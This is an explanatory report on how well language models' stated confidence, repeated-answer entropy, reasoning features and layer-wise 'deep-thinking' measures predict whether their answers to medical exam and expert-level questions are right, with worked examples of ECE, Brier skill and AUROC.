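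To stay calibrated, a model has to lower its confidence as questions get harder, and a more capable model won't necessarily do so. Byun and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on medical image questions, and all eight were overconfident. The largest version of Qwen3-VL was more accurate than the smallest (65% against 56%), but its mean confidence was also higher (95% against 86%), so both versions were overconfident by 30 points.

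### A small model on three image sets

Senoglu and colleagues measured the effect of difficulty with two small models that read images, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They used 3,000 questions from OmniMedVQA, 2,000 from PMC-VQA and 2,000 from MedXpertQA's image set. The models gave a short rationale, an answer and a confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers also trained the models to state better confidence, using 4,000 other OmniMedVQA questions. These are the results for MedGemma-4B:

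| Set | Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score from always stating the accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | Original | 0.705 | 0.146 | 0.219 | 0.208 | 0.628 |
| OmniMedVQA | Trained | 0.805 | 0.184 | 0.111 | 0.157 | 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | Original | 0.455 | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.248 | 0.533 |
| PMC-VQA | Trained | 0.463 | 0.097 | 0.243 | 0.249 | 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | Original | 0.238 | 0.656 | 0.617 | 0.181 | 0.486 |
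| MedXpertQA | Trained | 0.234 | 0.184 | 0.257 | 0.179 | 0.514 |

The original model's accuracy fell by 47 points from the easiest set to the hardest, and its ECE rose by 51. If the model was overconfident in every group of answers, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives 85%, 90% and 89% for the three sets in order of difficulty. Its actual mean confidence on OmniMedVQA was about 81%, since the paper reports means of 83% for right answers and 76% for wrong ones. So the model was no less confident on the harder sets, and was probably more confident.

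The Brier scores support this. If the original MedGemma-4B had always stated 90.0% confidence on PMC-VQA and 89.4% on MedXpertQA, its scores would have been 0.446 and 0.612, almost the same as the reported 0.445 and 0.617. It therefore behaved much like the imaginary model that always states 90%.

#### What the training changed

To train the model, Senoglu and colleagues made four versions of each question by keeping the image or replacing it with a black one, and by keeping the options or shuffling them and replacing the wrong ones. The model answered each version ten times, and its share of right answers became the target for its confidence on that version. For example, if it got 7 out of 10 right with the image and 3 out of 10 without it, it should learn to state about 70% and 30%.

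The training penalised the squared difference between confidence and this target, as the Brier score does. A second penalty pulled confidence towards 50% to prevent extreme values. A third applied when removing the image or changing the options changed confidence and accuracy by different amounts. The fourth and last penalty discouraged changes to the answers themselves.

On MedXpertQA, the training cut ECE from 0.656 to 0.184, but AUROC rose only from 0.486 to 0.514, which is still about chance. The model's confidence fell, but it still did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score of 0.257 is well above the 0.179 it would have scored by always stating 23% confidence. If the trained model was still overconfident in every group, its mean confidence was about 42%. Stating 42% every time would have scored about 0.21, so in that case the variation in its confidence made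 the score worse.

On OmniMedVQA, AUROC rose from 0.628 to 0.926 while ECE got slightly worse. The trained model's mean confidence was about 64% and its accuracy was 80.5%, so most of the calibration error was now underconfidence, probably because of the pull towards 50%. A hospital would still prefer the trained model, since confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones is easy to rescale even if it is too low.

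Senoglu and colleagues also counted how many wrong answers the model would recommend to a doctor if it made recommendations only when its confidence was at least 6 out of 10. On MedXpertQA, the training reduced these from 76 to 25 per 100 patients. This drop may overstate the safety gain, because with AUROC near 0.5 the model probably withheld right answers at about the same rate as wrong ones. About three in four of the remaining recommendations would still be wrong.

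These results can't show whether confidence becomes uninformative on hard questions in general, because MedGemma-4B could barely answer the MedXpertQA questions. It scored 24%, while random guessing would score 20% with the dataset's five options or 25% with the four in the researchers' prompt. If its correct answers were mostly lucky guesses, no confidence signal could have identified them. Qwen2-VL-7B had the same problem, with 20% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.50 before training and 0.49 after.

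Rescaling is an easier way to reduce ECE, but it has the same limitation. Byun and colleagues used questions with known answers to fit Platt scaling, a correction related to temperature scaling. For open-ended questions, it cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042. AUROC did not change, because the correction keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

### Larger models on exam questions

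Boie and colleagues tested the stated confidence of six larger models on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. They did not report AUROC. The table includes the sum of each model's accuracy and ECE because the model's mean confidence can't be higher than that sum, and equals it if the model is overconfident throughout.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
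| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 0.063 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4 | 0.094 | 99.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6 | 0.060 | 94.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6 | 0.091 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 0.127 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6 | 0.092 | 93.8 |

Gemini 2.5 had the second-best accuracy but the second-worst ECE. Boie and colleagues describe it as overconfident, so it may have stated close to 100% confidence for nearly every question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had lower ECEs, but this doesn't show that their confidence would help a doctor spot a wrong answer, because a model that always stated 94.6% and was right 88.6% of the time would also have an ECE of 0.060.

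Some of the measured error is also due to chance. If a perfectly calibrated model stated 88% for 100 questions, its ECE would average about 0.03, because the number of right answers varies by luck. It would be higher if the answers were spread over several confidence groups. The ECEs in the table are averages over specialties with 100 questions each, so they overstate the models' miscalibration, and the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is not evidence that either is better calibrated.

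Average ECE was lowest for skin (0.041), the specialty with the highest accuracy, and highest for social and preventive medicine (0.141), the specialty with the lowest accuracy. A model that is about equally confident in every specialty would produce this pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that models are better at detecting their own likely errors in dermatology. Hospitals still face a higher risk of confident errors in preventive medicine.

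#### Decision models

Some newer systems, called decision models or System 1 models, take a question with fixed options and return a probability for each option instead of writing text. They usually respond in under a second. Several were trained specifically to make these probabilities match how often the answers are correct.

*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 decision models on the 1,273 MedQA test questions. Their accuracy ranged from 68% to 89%, compared with 78% to 97% for 15 configurations of ordinary generative models. The decision models' AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.90, but error rates at the same level of confidence could differ between models. Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, gave 877 answers a probability of at least 90%, and 1.7% of these were wrong. For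 Solar Decide Flash, 12.8% of such answers were wrong.

Freyer and colleagues did not collect confidence from the generative models, so their study can't show which type is better calibrated. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) compared two decision models, Clef and Clef-flash, with the generative models they are based on. Across a range of medical tasks, the median ECE was 0.07 for Clef and 0.13 for its generative counterpart, and 0.12 for Clef-flash and 0.20 for its counterpart. With reasoning turned on, the generative models were about 3 to 5 points more accurate.

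Yang and colleagues included MedXpertQA among their 86 tasks, but these medians don't show how well calibrated the models were on it. Their AUROC figures measure how well the probabilities separate right answer options from wrong ones, rather than the models' right answers from their wrong answers, so they can't be compared with the other AUROC figures here.

### Confidence on expert-level questions

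*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing the calibration of a current frontier model on expert-level questions. It compared Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which had to state a probability for every option. The hard question set, DiagnosisArena-MCQ, has 915 diagnostic cases from leading journals. Its makers removed cases that language models solved easily and based the wrong options on mistakes by reasoning models. The exam-style set, MetaMedQA, is a version of MedQA that includes some unanswerable questions.

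| Model | Set | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | MetaMedQA | 82.7 | 97.3 | 0.146 | 0.801 |
| GPT-6 Sol | DiagnosisArena-MCQ | 82.4 | 90.8 | 0.084 | 0.768 |
| Jev | MetaMedQA | 74.8 | 81.1 | 0.063 | 0.845 |
| Jev | DiagnosisArena-MCQ | 59.8 | 69.9 | 0.105 | 0.645 |

GPT-6 Sol was better calibrated on the diagnostic cases than on the exam questions, mostly because MetaMedQA included 162 unanswerable questions, for which the right choice was "I don't know or cannot answer". GPT-6 Sol chose that answer for only 8.6% of them, and the rest account for about 148 of its 237 errors. On the other questions its accuracy was about 93%, so if its mean confidence there was also 97%, it was overconfident by only four or five points. The gap on the diagnostic cases was larger, at 8 points, as one would expect on harder questions.

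GPT-6 Sol also lowered its confidence on the diagnostic cases, and its confidence still separated right from wrong answers fairly well. On MedXpertQA, the small image models didn't lower their confidence, and their confidence didn't separate right from wrong answers well. Jev did lower its confidence, but its AUROC fell by 0.20.

Jev's results show that a confidence threshold can transfer badly from one set of medical questions to another. Two studies tested the same version of Jev and measured its accuracy on answers with a probability of at least 90%. Freyer and colleagues found 98.3% accuracy on MedQA, while Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found 93.4% on MetaMedQA and 75.9% on DiagnosisArena-MCQ. A hospital that set this threshold using MedQA's licensing questions would expect fewer than 2 errors per 100 accepted answers, but would get about 24 on the difficult diagnoses in DiagnosisArena-MCQ.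 However, Jev reached the threshold on only 17% of those diagnostic cases, compared with 69% of the MedQA questions.

#### MedXpertQA

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence could be used to decide when to look up medical documents before answering. For Qwen2.5-32B, an older open-weight model, a token-probability measure of confidence had an AUROC of 0.781 on MedQA but 0.506 on MedXpertQA's text set, where 0.5 is chance level. Documents helped much more on MedXpertQA, raising accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%, but the model's confidence was not useful for identifying which questions needed them.

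The paper reports the MedXpertQA figure as 0.506 in one table, 0.45 in another and 0.391 for a sample of 200 questions. All three are at or below chance, so the main result holds, but they are weak evidence for the stronger claim that high confidence was a sign of a wrong answer.

Part of the result is again due to guessing. If the model picks at random from the ten options whenever it can't answer a question, 14.8% accuracy means that it could answer only about 5% of the questions, and nearly two-thirds of its right answers were lucky guesses. Even if its confidence perfectly separated guesses from other answers, its AUROC could not be much above 0.68.

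This explanation doesn't work for the five newer, much larger models that She and colleagues also tested. Each model gave a confidence rating from 1 to 5 for 200 questions per set.

| Model | MedQA accuracy (%) | MedQA AUROC | MedXpertQA accuracy (%) | MedXpertQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5 | 0.869 | 57.5 | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0 | 0.842 | 45.0 | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0 | 0.542 | 41.0 | 0.408 |
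| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0 | 0.815 | 31.0 | 0.532 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0 | 0.461 | 30.5 | 0.493 |

Qwen3.7-Plus answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, so few of its correct answers can have been lucky guesses. By the same calculation, its AUROC could therefore have been as high as 0.96, but it was 0.614. This is the best evidence here that stated confidence becomes less informative on expert-level questions, even when the model can answer many of them.

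The MedQA figures are uncertain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, got only eight questions wrong, so its AUROC there has a margin of error of about 0.2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 also had poor AUROC on both sets, which difficulty alone doesn't easily explain.

She and her colleagues call these results calibration, but they report AUROC, which measures discrimination, and not ECE. None of these studies gives the ECE of a leading closed model on MedXpertQA. GPT-6 Sol's results on DiagnosisArena-MCQ are encouraging, but they cover one model on one set of multiple-choice diagnoses, so they are weak evidence about treatment decisions or free-text answers.

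### Comparing calibration between easy and hard sets

An evaluator who finds a higher ECE on a harder set of questions should first check whether the model's confidence changed. If accuracy fell by 40 points and mean confidence by 5, the model hardly responded to the difficulty. If confidence fell by 35, it responded well but not quite enough. ECE alone doesn't distinguish a model that became more confident from one whose confidence stayed the same, so test reports should always include accuracy and mean confidence.

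Raw Brier scores are also hard to compare between sets. Always stating the true accuracy gives 0.05 at 95% accuracy, 0.25 at 50% and 0.18 at 24%. A fairer comparison measures how much the model improves on this baseline:

Brier skill = 1 − Brier / (a(1 − a))

A skill score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model's confidence is no better than stating its overall accuracy on the set for every question. The original MedGemma-4B scores −0.05 on OmniMedVQA, −0.79 on PMC-VQA and −2.40 on MedXpertQA. After training, it scores 0.29, 0.02 and −0.43. Training helped on all three sets, but the confidence was clearly better than the baseline only on OmniMedVQA. This baseline is demanding, since nobody knows a model's accuracy on a new set in advance.

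Studies also define the Brier score differently. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho add up the squared errors for all the options, so the score ranges from 0 to 2, and they warn against comparing such scores between benchmarks with different numbers of options.

AUROC doesn't depend directly on average accuracy, so it is more suitable for comparing question sets, but lucky guesses pull it towards 0.5. Giving each question more answer options reduces this problem. If a model's accuracy is close to chance, the evaluator should report that the model can't do the task, and test its confidence on questions it can sometimes answer.

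AUROC should also be calculated separately for easy and hard questions. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 exam questions right, with 95% confidence in every answer, and 30 of 100 expert-level questions right, with 80% confidence in every answer. Within each set, AUROC is 0.5. For all 200 questions, it is 0.81, because the model is more confident on the set where it is more often right. This difference in confidence helps a hospital that gets both kinds of question, but it doesn't help a specialist decide which expert-level answers to trust.

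To compare two models, the evaluator should give them the same questions, ask for confidence in the same way, and use the same confidence groups. To compare one model on easy and hard questions, the evaluator can sort the questions by how many doctors answered them correctly, then calculate accuracy, mean confidence and AUROC at each level of difficulty. Sorting by doctors' results avoids the bias of selecting questions by a model's own mistakes. Each level needs a few hundred questions, because even with 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.08.

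## Using repeated answers and written reasoning as warning signs

On expert-level questions, a model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. An evaluator who sees only the text can also look for warning signs in how much the answers vary when the model gets the same question several times, and in how it writes out its reasoning.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings. The evaluator asks a question several times, with some randomness in the output, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. The formula is:

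H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of answers in group j. Suppose ten answers to a multiple-choice question split 7, 2 and 1 over three options. With natural logarithms:

H = −(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Ten identical answers would give 0, and an even split over four options would give the maximum, 1.39. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which would give 1.16 bits instead of 0.80.

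A simpler measure is the share of answers that match the most common one, which is 70% here. That share would still be 70% if the answers split 7, 1, 1 and 1, but the entropy would rise to 0.94. Entropy is not a probability, so an evaluator has to convert it before calculating ECE. Dividing the entropy by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence of 42% for the original split, although 70% of the answers agree. Any such conversion needs checking against questions with known answers.

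Free-text answers are harder to group. Evaluators usually have a second language model check whether each of two answers implies the other. Two names for the same disease are grouped together, but "pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia" count as a disagreement because pneumonia need not be bacterial, even if the treatment would be the same. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) applies this grouping to lists of possible diagnoses and flags a case for review when the entropy passes a threshold.

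Grouping answers by meaning can make a large difference. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 for Gemma-7B's answers to biomedical questions, compared with 0.68 for an entropy that ignores meaning. On general trivia questions, the scores were closer, at 0.79 and 0.76.

Repeated sampling adds little when the answer is a single letter. If the model gives B a probability of 0.7, ten samples will contain about seven Bs, which is only a rough estimate of the same probability. Sampling adds more when the model reasons first, because its reasoning can differ each time, or when the evaluator reorders the options between runs.

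### Results across specialties and question types

Testoni and Calixto compared semantic entropy with three scores that take less computation, using ten open-weight models. One score averages the token probabilities over the answer, another combines them into a probability for the whole text, and for the third, the model rereads its answer and states how certain it is. (They also tested conformal prediction, which returns a set of likely options instead of a score.) Semantic entropy, calculated from ten answers with the options reordered each time, did best overall on discrimination and calibration.

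The comparison left out one strong alternative, the probability of the chosen option's letter. Both probability scores it included covered the full text of the answer, so an unusual phrase could lower them even if the model strongly favoured one option. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) also tested the letter's probability, using 1,680 questions about medical images. The letter's probability had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy for ten of twelve models and needed only one run. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.66, partly because the models got only 34% to 47% of the questions right and some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses. When a model answers directly and its provider supplies token probabilities, an evaluator should try the letter's probability before running the model ten times.

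Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, had the best AUROC overall and on all six question types. It also came first in obstetrics and gynaecology, where it got only about 51% of the questions right. Testoni and Calixto give exact overall figures for a second set of runs, with more randomness in the answers:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.2 | 0.868 | 0.101 |
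| Mistral-7B | 47.4 | 0.665 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3 | 0.806 | 0.048 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 69.9 | 0.856 | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 76.7 | 0.898 | 0.119 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.4 | 0.873 | 0.040 |
| s1.1-32B | 83.7 | 0.852 | 0.081 |

DeepSeek-R1-70B had the highest AUROC in these runs, so the smallest model's lead depended on the settings. The smallest model still scored remarkably well for one that gets most questions wrong. This may be because a small model chooses partly by position when it doesn't know the answer, so its choice changes when the options are reordered. A larger model's remaining mistakes may be more stable. High AUROC alone doesn't make the small model useful, because even a perfect filter would send more than half of the questions to a person.

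Reliability also varied by specialty. OpenBioLLM-70B, which has extra medical training, did well in biomedical engineering but less well in cardiology and infectious diseases. Testoni and Calixto tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 separately. Its AUROC ranged from 0.71 in clinical laboratory science to 0.95 in clinical psychology, excluding speech and language pathology. The clinical psychology figure is based on only six or seven wrong answers, so the true range may be narrower.

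The calibration figures for the OpenAI models look wrong. In speech and language pathology, GPT-4.1 was right 31% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.50, yet the reported average of its ECE and Brier score is 0.016. An AUROC of 0.50 means its confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the Brier score alone should be at least about 0.21.

The six question types were diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic test, definition, procedure and other. Definitions were the easiest for most models, and procedures were among the hardest. OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate on procedures, at 71.5%, but had the worst discrimination and calibration there. In general, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones less well on the harder types. These results include the speech and language pathology questions, on which every model scored close to chance, and this may partly explain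 the weaker separation.

### Length, questions and "Wait"

Ten runs per question can be too slow or expensive for a busy clinic, so Testoni and Calixto looked for signs of uncertainty in a single run. Reasoning models often write "Wait" before reconsidering a step, or include questions in their reasoning. For each response, the researchers counted the reasoning tokens, the self-posed questions, and the occurrences of "Wait". They fitted a linear regression on 40% of the questions to predict whether the answer was right, and tested it on the other 60%.

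For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the regression was:

confidence = 0.827 − 0.093 × length − 0.020 × questions − 0.084 × waits

The constant is close to the model's accuracy, which suggests that each feature is measured in standard deviations from its average. In that case, a typical response gets a confidence of 83%, and one a standard deviation above average on all three features gets 63%. A response one standard deviation below average on all three would get 102%, so the software has to cap the result at 100%.

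These are the results for the six common specialties:

| Signal | Runs | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-70B | AUROC, s1.1-32B | ECE, DeepSeek-R1-70B | ECE, s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.661 | 0.735 | 0.168 | 0.159 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 1 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| Three reasoning features | 1 | 0.793 | 0.769 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.051 | 0.065 |

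Testoni and Calixto conclude that the features closely match semantic entropy. That is fair for DeepSeek-R1-70B, where the features' AUROC was 0.04 lower. It is less well supported for s1.1-32B, where their AUROC was 0.09 lower and the probability of the whole answer did as well as the features without any fitting. The regression's lower ECE is also less impressive because the regression was trained on answers marked right or wrong, while semantic entropy had no such adjustment.

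The Brier scores show the difference between the two models more clearly. Both were right about 85% of the time, so always stating 85% confidence would score about 0.13. The regression scored 0.095 for DeepSeek-R1-70B but 0.116 for s1.1-32B, only slightly better than that baseline. Semantic entropy scored 0.088 for both.

The study covered only two models and exam-type questions, and the regression may not transfer to other models or question types. For s1.1-32B, the coefficient for "Wait" was positive (0.071), so at a given length, using the word more often was associated with correct answers. The features were also of little help for s1.1-32B in the less common specialties. Because the fitting and test questions came from the same sources, the results do not show how well the method would work on an expert-level set.

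Evidence from outside medicine suggests that counting words of hesitation in a model's reasoning could be a poor warning sign. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open-weight models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Counting words such as "wait" and "maybe" gave an AUROC of 0.81 for Qwen3-8B on one mathematics set, but this fell to 0.47 after correcting for length. The count was useful there only because longer responses contain more of these words. The AUROC for length itself was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other sets. A hospital using these features would therefore have to refit them for each model and type of question. Some developers also hide their models' raw reasoning, so the words in it can't be counted.

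### When the same wrong answer comes back every time

Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong. Suppose a hospital accepts an answer only if all ten runs agree. On 100 exam questions, 70 right answers and 4 wrong ones might pass, so about 5% of the accepted answers would be wrong. On 100 harder questions, 25 right answers and 15 wrong ones might pass, so about 38% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Asking each question 100 times instead of ten would not remove mistakes that the model makes every time.

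*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all mean the same as the original wrong answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when the wrong answers varied and 0.46 when they were self-consistent. The 0.46 follows almost directly from the definition, because semantic entropy measures variation in meaning and Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of it.

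Their result on model size is more informative. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. This fits the finding that semantic entropy can work well for a small, inaccurate medical model. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that, on a set of reading questions, Llama-3-8B produced identical output in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations.

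Reasoning can make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, without changing the models' weights. On a ten-option benchmark, the chance that two wrong answers from Qwen3-32B to the same question matched was 0.59 with reasoning off and 0.77 with it on. This chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. Agreement between runs was still a useful signal, with an AUROC across four benchmarks of 0.83 with reasoning on and 0.89 with it off. Reasoning also reduced the number of errors, so these results don't mean a hospital should turn it off.

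Fazla and colleagues found a related problem with medical images. When they replaced the right option with "None of the options is correct", the models' accuracy fell sharply but their uncertainty barely changed. Uncertainty on the original question still helped predict which answers would fail after the change, so it could be used to flag fragile answers in advance.

A study of eye charts shows that a model can answer consistently and still often be wrong. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, gave four chat products charts with 61 copies of the letter E, turned in different directions. On four of the charts, every E faced the same way. Gemini, in its Fast mode, reported the same direction for every letter on such a chart in 96% of trials, but only 43.0% of its readings across the charts were right. It read right-facing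 letters well but got none of the letters on the upward-facing chart right.

Wasif and colleagues measured consistency within one reply rather than across repeated samples. Within one reply, a model can simply repeat the direction it has just written. The least accurate system in the study would still have passed a consistency check.

Asking a different model can catch such errors. GPT read 97% of the upward-facing letters correctly, so comparing its answers with Gemini's would have exposed the problem. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But models can share mistakes, especially if they learned from the same outdated guideline, so their agreement does not prove that an answer is right.

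### Whether the written reasoning drives the answer

If all ten answers depend on the same misread test result, a doctor might spot the error by reading the model's written reasoning. This works only if the reasoning shows what led to the answer. Researchers test this by changing the question or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited clinical details in questions from four medical benchmarks. For example, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in a question about prevention. Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across eleven open-weight models, the reasoning did not reflect the edit and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases.

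That figure probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A doctor might also not mention a patient's changed age if it didn't affect the answer.

In a more direct second test, Xu and colleagues deleted or altered steps in the reasoning and had the model continue from there. The median change in accuracy across 14 models was about zero. The written steps were evidently not essential, although the models still had the full question and could have worked out the answer again. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning decorative, meaning that it does not determine the answer. It may still give a doctor a sound argument to check.

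In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models to name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 MedQA questions. Removing a named concept from the question changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. Changes were rarer where the model's answers were more consistent across repeated runs (correlation −0.47). Bolla and colleagues suggest that consistent answers may come from stable shortcuts.

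A simpler explanation for that correlation is chance. An answer that varies between runs will sometimes change after a removal regardless of what was removed, and the score does not subtract those changes. In the paper's example, the answer changed after "DiGeorge syndrome" was removed, but the question as printed does not contain that term.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. On 486 medical questions, this changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. Other models depended more on their written reasoning. For two DeepSeek-R1 models, deleting a sentence changed the answer to a mathematics problem more than 90% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% of the time on MedQA.

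The o4-mini results are doubtful. On a task that asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, o4-mini reached its original answer only 1.6% of the time when given a single sentence of its reasoning. Random guessing would match the original answer 50% of the time. Many of o4-mini's replies were probably not valid answers, and the test may have counted them as changed answers.

Deleting one reasoning step is also a mild test, because several findings often point to the same diagnosis, so losing one should not change the conclusion. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment for which overlapping evidence is a less convincing explanation. Only about 10% of the reasoning steps on medical questions mattered individually, and removing a step improved the model's predictions about as often as it harmed them.

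Written reasoning may affect a model's answers more on harder questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Many of the models in Xu and colleagues' study did about as well without it. But on MedXpertQA, DeepSeek-R1 scored well above the model it was built on, so its reasoning probably affects its answers there. Results from tests of whether reasoning affects answers to exam questions may therefore not apply to expert-level ones.

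*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work in which models kept writing reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. A reader cannot tell from the text when the model settled. With an open-weight model, an evaluator can examine the internal processing, for example by using the deep-thinking ratio to measure how late in the layers each token's prediction stops changing.

Hidden states may also help detect errors that repeated answers miss. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models often repeat with confidence. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, while probes that read the hidden states scored between 0.77 and 0.92. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples. Tan and colleagues found that probes also do worse on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones.

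## Measuring how late in the network an answer settles

An evaluator can measure how late a token's prediction stops changing by turning the hidden state after every layer into a provisional prediction, then finding the layer at which that prediction comes close to the final one. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* that answers to mathematics and science questions were usually right more often when they had more late-settling tokens. Nobody appears to have published a test on medical questions or an independent replication.

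### Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

To turn its final hidden state into token probabilities, a model first multiplies it by a large table of learned numbers, the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token. A technique called the logit lens applies the same steps to earlier layers:

pₗ = softmax(W hₗ)

Here hₗ is the hidden state after layer l, W is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a ten-layer model has written "The murmur suggests aortic". The reading might give the highest probability to "stenosis" at layer 5, "regurgitation" at layer 7 and "stenosis" again at layer 10.

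These readings are approximate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that earlier layers may hold information in a different format from the one the final step uses. A prediction that seems to settle late may therefore have been present earlier in a form the logit lens can't read. A variant called the tuned lens, detailed in *LLM Microscope* (2025), reduces this problem by training a small correction for each layer. Even a good reading shows only what information is present at a layer. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

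### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues read a prediction after every layer for each token the model generates. They measure how far each prediction is from the final one with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

Dₗ = H((p_L + pₗ)/2) − ½H(p_L) − ½H(pₗ)

Here p_L is the last layer's prediction, and H is entropy over the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 when the two predictions are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no tokens in common. The formula in the paper doesn't specify the base, but Chen and colleagues presumably used base 2, because they also try a threshold of 0.75. With natural logarithms the divergence can't exceed 0.69, so no token would count as late at that threshold.

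A token's settling depth is the first layer at which the divergence is 0.5 or less. This threshold is fairly loose. If the last layer gives one token a probability close to 1, an earlier layer meets the threshold by giving that token a probability of about 0.3, even if it gives a different token a higher probability.

A token counts as deep-thinking if its settling depth is at least 0.85 times the number of layers, rounded up. In GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, that means layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of generated tokens that are deep-thinking.

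In a ten-layer model, 0.85 × 10 rounds up to 9, so only tokens that settle at layer 9 or 10 count. These are invented divergences for five tokens, treating each word as one token:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Settling depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 3 |
| murmur | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 8 |
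| suggests | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 6 |
| aortic | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 9 |
| stenosis | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 5 |

Only "aortic" settles late, so the ratio is 1/5, or 20%. "Stenosis" counts as settled at layer 5, where its prediction first came close to the final one, even though the prediction then moved away and didn't return until layer 9. Chen and colleagues apply the threshold to the lowest divergence so far, which they describe as a strict notion of settling. Applying it to the divergence itself would give the same result, because both first reach 0.5 at the same layer.

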